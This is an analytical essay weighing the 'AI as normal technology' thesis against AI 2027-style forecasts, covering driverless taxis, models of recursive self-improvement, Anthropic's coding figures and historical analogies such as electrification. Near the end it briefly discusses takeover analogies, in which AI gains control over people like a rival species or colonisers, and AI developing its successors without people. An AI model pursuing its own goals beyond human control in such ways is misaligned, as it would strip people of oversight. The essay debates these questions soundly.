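One reader of Alexander's essay, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubted that data efficiency explains how fast people learn. To take a corner, a motorcyclist has to push the handlebars the "wrong" way. Instead of teaching this, instructors tell students to look where they want to go, and the students' bodies do almost everything right. The reader suspected that evolution had already built the necessary circuits, perhaps for balancing or for chasing prey, and that learners only connect them to new controls. An AI system without such circuits would be at a disadvantage even if it learned as much from each example as a person does.

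Someone replying to the comment agreed that teenagers start with useful skills but attributed these more to earlier learning. A person learning a thousandth task can draw on the previous 999, including driving games such as Mario Kart. An AI that had learned to walk in a humanoid robot might have the same advantage. The reader accepted that if this was the main explanation, AI could eventually learn to drive as quickly as people do.

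The objection does weaken Alexander's comparison. A seventeen-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours and has spent many of them learning how objects move and how to predict what other people will do, so the twenty hours at the wheel are only the end of a long training. But the objection doesn't show that real-world learning must take AI decades. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for motorways, so any skills it supplied must be general enough to apply to driving, and an AI system might acquire similar skills elsewhere. A company would also have to teach them only once, since it can copy the software into every car. The teenager shows that a learner with the right background can pick up driving quickly, but it remains uncertain whether AI can get that background without years of practice in the real world.

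### Can a laboratory teach messy work?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, their April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed on what evidence to watch for. Cotra asked what would happen if an AI trained on games, code and simulations became so good at learning that it needed little practice at real work. Narayanan said that broad transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his thesis, as would truly convincing simulations. He also thought AI systems could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers coding each one by hand, but he expected that they would often have to learn them inside real organisations.

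They disagreed about how far transfer is likely to go. Cotra thinks AI companies hope that ten million rounds of video games might reduce the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. That would cut *N* by a factor of a thousand, and she thinks the companies could succeed. In her view, today's agents may be unreliable because they lack one or two general skills, above all noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once AI reaches human level at these, it might become reliable without a huge effort to collect data. Narayanan put more weight on the consequences of errors. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because the research tools don't take consequential actions in the world. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

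Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and drafting an effective legal complaint. An agent that did such work reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell would also persuade him, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. So would a general personal assistant that worked well out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Cotra suggested records from inside AI companies showing that AI systems had risen to the level of team leaders and were moving large sums of money, and Narayanan said this would substantially change his views.

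Cotra's argument implies that she would have less reason to expect a sudden jump in ability if each new job kept requiring millions of real-world examples, however well AI did in simulations. She named no result that would end her worry. She would welcome such a world, because the main harms would first appear in smaller forms that people could learn to handle.

Neither of them knew of a good test of transfer. Outsiders don't know what a company has trained its model on, so they can't easily tell whether the model has learned a task or already knew it. The two discussed an experiment in which a model learned a language from a phrasebook, but both wanted to see fluency, which the experiment did not measure.

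Narayanan also doubted that any training could give an AI certain abilities, such as running a successful company. Success in business requires an edge over rivals, and the rivals could use copies of the same AI. Cotra agreed that such abilities depend on the competition.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo doesn't meet Narayanan's test, because it developed its cars through long trials on public roads, but it does show what happens once a company has done most of that work. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the company's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, in 15 markets. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, though its cars now drive nearly half their miles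 without a passenger.

The French site Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports Waymo's own safety figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards because people don't report every crash to the police. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the resulting rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for humans. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower.

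The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get almost no snow. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human average includes old cars, so automatic emergency braking may explain most of the gap. This makes the figures weaker evidence about the driving software, though pedestrians benefit either way.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, supports the general result on a smaller sample of about 50 million Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police and 81% fewer with injuries. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco,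 and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo has done less well on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in 2025 and paused them in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem. In November three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, partly because the failures had recurred after the company's fixes. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states. But an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's overall crash rate per million miles is falling.

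Waymo estimates that its cars have driven more than 300 human lifetimes' worth of miles, yet they still misjudged freeway roadworks that a new driver would probably recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite these failures as evidence that learning rare situations on real roads takes a long time, and Alexander can cite them as evidence that the software learns little from each mile. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows how efficiently a future system will learn.

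The growth in rides fits the normal-technology thesis less well. A safe enough car took two decades to develop, but rides then grew tenfold in about two years. The service is still tiny, though. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would cover roughly one in every 15,000 miles Americans drive.

### Limits on ability and limits on use

An AI system faces a limit on capability growth when it can't yet do a task, and a limit on deployment when it can do the task but laws, customers or safety requirements restrict its use. Waymo has faced both. Its cars could not reliably handle freeway construction zones, which is a gap in capability. Officials in some of the largest American cities also hesitate to admit Waymo, partly because it might eliminate driving jobs, and better software would not remove that objection.

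The need to prove that a car is safe also limits deployment, and learning from less data would not remove that need. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers on comparable streets have a crash with serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A new car would therefore have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. Even a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would need those miles, unless regulators accepted simulated ones as proof. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they know from long experience how people who pass it tend to drive.

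Waymo's fleet now drives fourteen million miles in about four weeks, but a company with a few dozen cars takes far longer. A major change to the software could also make some of the old evidence irrelevant. Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse them separately.

The evidence from driverless taxis supports a limit on deployment more strongly than a limit on capability growth. It shows that AI has learned slowly in one field where errors are costly and simulations are imperfect. It can't show that AI will always learn slowly there, and it says little about work such as programming, where a system can try many solutions and test them cheaply. This suits the emphasis on external limits in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but limits on deployment do not slow the self-improvement that Alexander expects inside AI companies. (Whether research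 has bottlenecks of its own is a separate matter.)

Cotra also objected that such limits mainly restrain people who follow the rules. Conservative hospitals and law firms may determine when AI takes over the last job, but she was more concerned about where AI first does something explosive, and she expected regulation to do little to slow harmful uses. Narayanan agreed that massive risks would arrive long before full automation. He thought the world already faced such risks without AI and was especially badly prepared for pandemics.

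## Will AI that does AI research break the speed limits?

The limits that hold back driverless taxis barely apply to an AI system that its developer uses in-house. On recursive self-improvement, Alexander therefore objects mainly that "AI as Normal Technology" says so little about it. In the AI Futures Project essay, he complains that his biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is "something of a sideshow" in their paper.

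Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI self-improvement in one paragraph of a section on the pace of AI research. They grant that self-improvement may be possible and might speed up the invention of new methods without bound. But AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

Alexander doesn't expect such a moment either, and his team's model contains no jumps. His only objection is that continuous growth doesn't have to be slow. He writes that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, since every point on it is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He is right, because a quantity that doubles every month grows smoothly and is still 4,096 times larger after a year. Calling progress "gradual" therefore doesn't settle how fast AI research could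 go. That depends on what holds it back inside an AI company.

### Crowded ideas and scarce chips

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives several reasons to doubt that more research brings faster progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite this analysis, suspect that AI has the same problem, since the transformer has dominated it for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses. Progress also depends on hardware, as neural networks had to wait for adequate graphics processors and the cost of computing still limits new techniques.

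Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI research to mountaineering, in which climbers often mistake a false summit for the top. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards general AI in two months. People now say that only one step is missing, such as learning from few examples, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this may turn out to be many steps.

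The citation study may not apply to a single company. Chu and Evans measured competition for other scientists' attention, and a laboratory that automates its research can test an unfashionable idea without persuading anyone else to read about it. But thousands of copies of one model might converge on the same ideas even more than people do, because they share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) count this against their own case in *Takeoff Forecast*, to which Alexander refers readers for the size of the jump. They guess that the lack of diversity could slow an automated laboratory by anything from a few per cent to about three quarters.

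### When the loop speeds up

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the company gets no more computing power for training, so all progress has to come from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. They focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

Better software makes better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times the value of the AI's research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

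Write *E* for the total effort so far and *S* for the quality of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do. Then *S* is proportional to *Eʳ*. If AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*, so

d*E*/d*t* = *kEʳ*,

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *E* shows that effort grows at the proportional rate *kE*^(*r*−1). If *r* is above 1, this rate rises as effort accumulates, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but gets slower and slower. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which gives the figures below.

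| *r* | Who estimates it | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace after software has improved 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 59% | 13 times the starting pace |
| 2 | Tom Davidson, 2022 | 71% | 5.7 times |
| 1.2 | Tom Davidson, by 2025 | 89% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | – (dividing line) | 100% | unchanged |
| 0.8 | – (illustration) | 119% | 0.4 times |

Davidson, whose economic model of AI takeoff Kokotajlo and Lifland adapted, later made an estimate that still implies mild acceleration. If *r* is 4, an infinite series of doublings would take about two and a half times as long as the first doubling. The doublings can't continue forever, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits.

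Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that broad use of AI will matter more than automated research. They think *r* is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the computing power and data that experiments need. If *r* did start above 1, they would expect it to fall below 1 soon afterwards and efficiency to improve less than tenfold in total.

Past progress gives some evidence about *r*. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1 in its model. But researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments over those years, which accounts for some of the improvement, so the true *r* for labour alone may be lower. Davidson and Houlden,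 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, hold computing power for experiments constant, as the question requires, but their answer still depends on the value of *r* they assume.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own value of *r* depends on a guess about how long people would take to improve an AI researcher. They suppose that an AI as good as a company's median researcher arrives after the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another five years to raise it to the level of the best researcher. Total effort would then have grown from 10 years to 15, or about 0.6 doublings. They estimate that such an AI would make research five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings, so *r* is 2.3 divided by 0.6, or about 4. They point out that *r* would be only 2.3 if people needed ten years instead of five.

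They defend a high *r* by arguing that Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. This leaves out abilities that the old algorithm could never have reached. They write that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not play as well as the best computer programs even if he studied for billions of years. The example gives a good reason to think Davidson's measure is too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

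### More than a century of research in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland use this mechanism to forecast dates by dividing the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, they estimate how long people would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed up the work. They assume that the first milestone, the superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Projected date |
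|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's job, only faster and more cheaply | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best researcher's job | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every mental task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

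The three stages add up to 118 years of human research, which the model compresses into about thirteen months. These are median estimates, and they are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between June 2027 and some time after 2100. Their 80% range for the last stage runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. The forecast is therefore wide enough to include the slow progress that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

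The speed estimates are also rough. For the 25-fold figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed the ways automated researchers would help, estimated the effect of each, and multiplied the estimates. The result was 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They then tried two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24, and were surprised at how closely these agreed.

In one of these methods, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine speeding up everyone at the company 30 times. The staff would then have only a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of their own work. From an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, which they adjusted downwards, Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that this would cut the pace per working hour to about 22% of normal, for an overall speedup of roughly 7 times. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 because every worker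 would be as good as the best, then make a deduction for the lack of diversity. The other method starts from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies.

Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight friends of the forecasters who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The close agreement between 26 and 24 is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their surveys were small, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

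### The slowest part of the work

The simplest objection to such speeds is the calculation that showed why faster coding barely shortens a software release. Engineers call it Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the research *s* times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times faster.

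Kokotajlo and Lifland accept something very close to this for the superhuman coder. They assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because the laboratory still has to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. The formula gives the same result if coding makes up about 81% of the work. They reached the fivefold figure differently, mainly by asking how a company with instant coding would use its chips. For instance, it could give its most important project all the computing power for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished.

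They disagree with the objection over what they call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work needed for a discovery stays the same, but a researcher with better taste might need far fewer experiments. If each experiment becomes *k* times as valuable, the whole speed-up is multiplied by *k*. With the numbers above and *k* at 3, research would go nearly eleven times faster, even with no speed-up in the slow 20%.

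This answers the claim that a fixed bottleneck makes large speed-ups impossible, but the size of the speed-up still depends on how large *k* can get. The eight friends estimated that a company whose staff all had the taste of its best researcher would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI could eventually go at least a thousand times beyond the best humans. They argue that a few people are far better than the rest and that nothing suggests the best have reached a ceiling. Alexander argues the same way about forecasting. In both cases, the argument shows only that nobody knows where the ceiling is.

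Computing power also limits how much research taste can help. Even a well-chosen experiment needs chips to run on, and the value of some ideas only becomes clear at full scale.

### An error in the first model

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland described a mistake in the team's original forecast of when AI would automate coding. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. But researchers use up the easy ideas as they go. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI could speed up today's research a million times but has almost reached the limits of what software can do. Progress would be very slow because hardly anything would be left to discover.

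The AI Futures Project's revised model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Most of the change came from correcting how the old model handled automated research, and less came from new evidence about AI.

The new model describes the feedback loop with two numbers, *M* and β. A tenfold improvement in software multiplies the laboratory's research effort by 10^*M*. The next tenfold improvement requires the laboratory to multiply its total research so far by 10^β. Progress accelerates if *M* is greater than β, which is the same condition as before with *M*/β in place of *r*. Lifland and his colleagues estimate β from the history of AI since the 2010s. They estimate *M* by combining surveys about the gap between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert human level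 in other fields.

Lifland recalled in the interview that the new model predicts even infinitely fast coding would speed up research only about 15 times, because experiments would still need chips. He expects an intelligence explosion to come mostly from better research taste, if it comes at all. In some simulations AI goes from automating all research to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025 he put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% for less than a year and 60% for less than three years. By his estimate, the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, was therefore less likely than not.

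### When the forecasters expect it now

The revised model's first milestone, an automated coder, is easier to reach than the old model's. It is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI. The AI no longer has to be 30 times faster than the programmers. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for this milestone was mid-2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

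Both have since moved their dates earlier again. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median was now mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, which would put his near the start of 2031. The August interview gives later dates because Lifland recorded it before that update. In it, he said his published dates might be too late, citing a new Claude model and the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool.

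In the same AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median date of about 2036 for superintelligence. He thought the step from automated coding to superintelligence would most likely take around two years, with a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all mental tasks by the end of 2027.

These dates depend heavily on one trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person needs for the programming tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This "time horizon" has doubled repeatedly, and the forecasters extrapolate it to the point where AI can do a whole coding team's work. Lifland thinks the doublings will speed up, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. In the old model, he assumed that each doubling takes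 90% as long as the one before. On that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. Changing the 90% to 95% doubles that time.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and arrive at 2045. Lifland replied that forecasters can't avoid this problem until they find a trend that more people agree on how to extrapolate. He now sets the rate using several considerations, but most of them are still judgements. His December forecast reflects this, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and another 10% chance that it will not arrive before 2085. One reason for the late dates is that AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips and staff. If AI has not automated its own development by the 2030s, Lifland expects the inputs to research to grow much more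 slowly.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the direct evidence on AI doing AI research comes from companies that have something to gain from it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems. The Decoder gives a higher share in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Fortune notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a reason to impress investors.

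The figures are plausible, but they measure how much code Anthropic produces and are weak evidence of how much better its models get. AI can write ten lines where a person would have written three, and much of the code in a company has nothing to do with research. By Amdahl's law, if coding were 40% of the work and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.5 times faster. It would go twice as fast only if coding were at least 57% of the work.

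Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This fits the bottleneck model well, but it is also consistent with *AI 2027*, in which AI makes algorithms improve only 50% faster by early 2026. In the scenario, the pace reaches three times normal by January 2027, so a laboratory would have to speed up a great deal within months to match it.

Anthropic's experience also qualifies Alexander's claim that little stops an AI laboratory from using its latest model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise the problem, because even the most eager user of AI has had to change how its staff work. But Claude still came to write most of the company's code, and a laboratory with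 strong reasons to hurry may solve such problems much sooner than a hospital would. It could also have AI review the code, if it trusted AI to find its own mistakes.

Anthropic's figures are about code, the part of the work that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master first. They think carrying out experiments is easier to automate than choosing them, because AI has plenty of code to learn from and programmers can check whether code works. But Lifland expects any explosion to come mostly from better taste in choosing experiments, so these figures don't test the most important part of his forecast.

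It has also become harder to measure how much AI speeds up research. The obvious method is to compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't. But Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that too few people were willing to give up AI for a study. METR's tasks were also nearly too easy for the best models. If companies want outsiders to believe their claims, they will probably have to open their records.

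Anthropic does not claim to have reached full self-improvement. According to The Decoder, the company considers three futures possible. Progress could stall because of energy or chip shortages, people could keep deciding the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI could develop its successors entirely without people. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of one in its data, and it places itself on the second path. On that path, a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor could still describe this enormous change in how research is done as people supervising a powerful tool.

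### Limits outside the laboratory

Even if the loop worked and a company built AI far better than people at AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect limits outside the system to prevent superintelligence. They also write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that researchers are "nowhere close" to such a loop. They say they have since found many more unsolved research problems than they had realised, and they suspect AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

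The argument combines two kinds of limit. Some affect the building of AI, such as the supply of chips or the need to learn a job by doing it. Others affect what people let AI do, such as laws and the habits of organisations. Only the first kind can stop a laboratory from reaching superintelligence. A shortage of computing power might do so, and it is also the limit that makes Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations fizzle, so the two sides are closer on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

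It is less clear whether AI research could remove the need to learn on the job. If AI has to practise medicine or management in real organisations to become good at them, research inside a laboratory could produce a superb AI researcher that is a mediocre doctor. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that most of the skill would transfer. They allow for the further progress needed to go from mastering research to mastering everything, but treat it as a modest part of their last stage. They give little evidence for this guess, which matters a great deal because they define superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at every mental task.

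Kokotajlo accepts that outside limits exist. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, that companies will automate AI research first, and that most people will still be doing their jobs much as before when superintelligence arrives. He said real-world bottlenecks would hit after that. When the interviewer asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow learners would delay things, he answered, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in *AI 2027*."

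He based the year on how fast the United States converted car factories to build bombers in the Second World War. He then assumed that superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster than people did. He again based this factor on differences between people. He said that Elon Musk can build up an industry perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be able to beat Musk by at least as much. He thought competition with China and the prospect of profit would create the political will that the war created in the 1940s.

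The wartime example shows that laws and habits can change within months when a government wants them to, and none of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow diffusion involves that kind of pressure. But that change depended on the government and the public agreeing on the goal, as Americans did when they were building bombers in 1942. A company that asked for the same powers to let AI run a robot economy would have to win that agreement first, and many people would have good reasons to refuse. The factor of five has even less support, because one industrialist's success is little evidence of how quickly a machine could pour concrete, train workers or get electricity to a new factory.

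Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system "and should be", so they are recommending that people keep those limits as well as predicting that they will hold. If a government removed the limits to race a rival, that would go against both their advice and their forecast. They have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves self-improvement, which would make no sense if the outside limits were certain to hold whatever happened in the laboratory. They evidently believe that the limits would probably hold. That is a more modest claim than their main text makes, and it depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure.

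## Which past technologies is AI like? Electrification and the Industrial Revolution

Nobody can yet observe how companies and governments will treat AI far more capable than today's, so both sides argue from history. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the electrification of factories. Their critics think this comparison makes AI look slower and tamer than it is, and they prefer other precedents.

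### Forty years of dynamos

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David studied the spread of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, to explain why American firms had bought large numbers of computers without becoming noticeably more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his findings in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

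Factory owners had good reasons to hesitate before electrifying. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. Manufacturers gained much more once they gave machines their own motors and rebuilt the factory around the production line, with machines placed in the order of the work. Workers also gained more autonomy, so manufacturers had to change how they hired and trained them. Manufacturers had to find the best arrangement for each industry by experiment.

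David's comparison held up well after he published it. American productivity growth rose in the second half of the 1990s, about four decades after large firms began to buy computers, and many economists gave information technology much of the credit. But two technologies with similar delays aren't enough to show that other technologies will also take forty years.

### What carries over to AI

AI users also have to reorganise their work before they gain much. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan gave the example of the internet, which let people look up a fact at once instead of going to a library. The other steps in knowledge work took as long as before, so the tenfold rise in productivity that people had expected didn't follow. Something similar has happened with AI in radiology. According to Ethan Zuckerman's article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology,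 yet it has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a prediction about their profession that he has since withdrawn.

The physical side of electrification applies much less to AI. Power companies had to build stations and lay cables, and an owner with a working steam plant had a strong reason to keep it until it wore out. AI reaches most offices through computers they already own. An insurance company has to change habits, contracts and legal duties to use it, but doesn't have to replace machinery. The comparison fits better where AI has to run robots in a factory.

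AI can also do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory, but Alexander, in the AI Futures Project essay, expects AI to help with the planning and paperwork for a refit. This is the best reason to expect a delay shorter than forty years. However, most firms surveyed in early 2026 still reported no gain in productivity, so AI has not yet sped up the adjustment much.

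Dynamos never designed better dynamos. Thompson makes the same point about cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". This difference from AI matters a great deal if recursive self-improvement works but very little if it doesn't, so the choice of precedent can't settle whether it works.

### Smartphones, rockets and rival species

Helens most directly accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of choosing their comparisons selectively. She accepts that electricity may show that general-purpose technologies reshape economies slowly, but she doubts that AI belongs in the same class. She thinks social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and all three took off within years. She also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor generalise too readily from failed predictions of upheaval. She argues that this reasoning,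 taken to its limit, implies that no change can be greater than those before it. She calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is.

The logic of the last point is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that larger changes are impossible. Her preferred examples are also selective. Smartphones look fast because she counts how soon people began to use them, while David measured how soon factories produced more. Dynamos were widespread long before they raised productivity, so AI could still follow the same path as electrification despite its high adoption figures.

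In the Bankless debate, Narayanan drew on earlier technologies, while Kokotajlo drew on earlier occasions when people had transformed an economy or an industry, whatever tools they used, such as the wartime conversion of American factories. To estimate how much a better manager could speed things up, Kokotajlo compared the rocket makers SpaceX and Boeing. He thought SpaceX made progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligent systems might be three to five times as fast as SpaceX.

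SpaceX is a risky example because Kokotajlo knew it had succeeded. Many other rocket companies started with similar ambitions and went bankrupt or fell behind. A fair estimate of what talent can do for a rocket company would have to include those companies, though their failures don't show that SpaceX's speed was luck.

Some comparisons come from outside the history of technology. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Kokotajlo compared AI to aliens landing on Earth. During the debate, he first said that people would hesitate to let aliens run their armies and companies, then remarked that similar things had happened all the time under colonialism.

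The arrival of humans shows that a more capable species can take control away from others without hating them. It is little guide to how quickly AI could do so, since humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the planet. The comparison also leaves out that people build AI, sell it and decide where to use it, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution. It works only if AI will pursue goals of its own and people will be unable to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity works only if AI remains a tool, so each comparison assumes much of what the other side disputes.

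Narayanan came close to admitting this at the end of the debate, when he was asked why informed people disagree so widely about AI. He said they start from different assumptions and give weight to different historical analogies.

### What would count as evidence to the contrary?

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the comparison with electrification and the Industrial Revolution as a default. They acknowledge obvious differences between AI and past technologies, but they expect well-established patterns of diffusion to apply "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is an exception. This is a reasonable starting point, since inventors and investors have often promised more than their products delivered.

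How heavy the burden should be depends on how many good precedents there are. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet as technologies whose effects took decades. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to reason from few cases, estimates the chance that the next case will match *n* earlier ones, all alike, as

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With three slow precedents, the chance that the next technology will also be slow is 4/5, or odds of four to one. An observation four times as likely under fast change as under slow change would divide those odds by four, making them even. This calculation assumes that every possible frequency of slow change was equally likely at the start, which is debatable, and a longer list of slow technologies would give a higher probability. But the essay's three examples support a presumption of slow change that moderately strong evidence could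 overturn.

Much of the economic news so far does little to show whether Kokotajlo or Narayanan is right. Kokotajlo told Narayanan that he too expected 2027 to look much like 2025, because in his scenario AI transforms the economy only after superintelligence arrives. The average growth and low unemployment that Thompson noted are therefore almost as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Narayanan's.

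It would be much better evidence if output rose sharply within a few years in an industry that had to reorganise to achieve this, such as law or insurance. That would break the pattern David described, which high adoption figures alone cannot do. AI that did entire jobs would also be better evidence, because an employer who can put a system straight into an existing job has less need to redesign everything around it. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson quotes, says this has not happened to any job that existed in 2022, "not even translator or customer support associate". Faster progress inside AI companies would be evidence about one unusual industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect delays elsewhere.

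Their reliance on precedents is in tension with another passage in the same essay, where they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from AI and write that there is "no useful reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. They can fairly reply that new products have spread through economies many times, while no AI has ever caused a global catastrophe. But then the history of electrification is a precedent only for how AI might spread, and offers no reassurance about catastrophe.

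### Can "normal" cover the Industrial Revolution?

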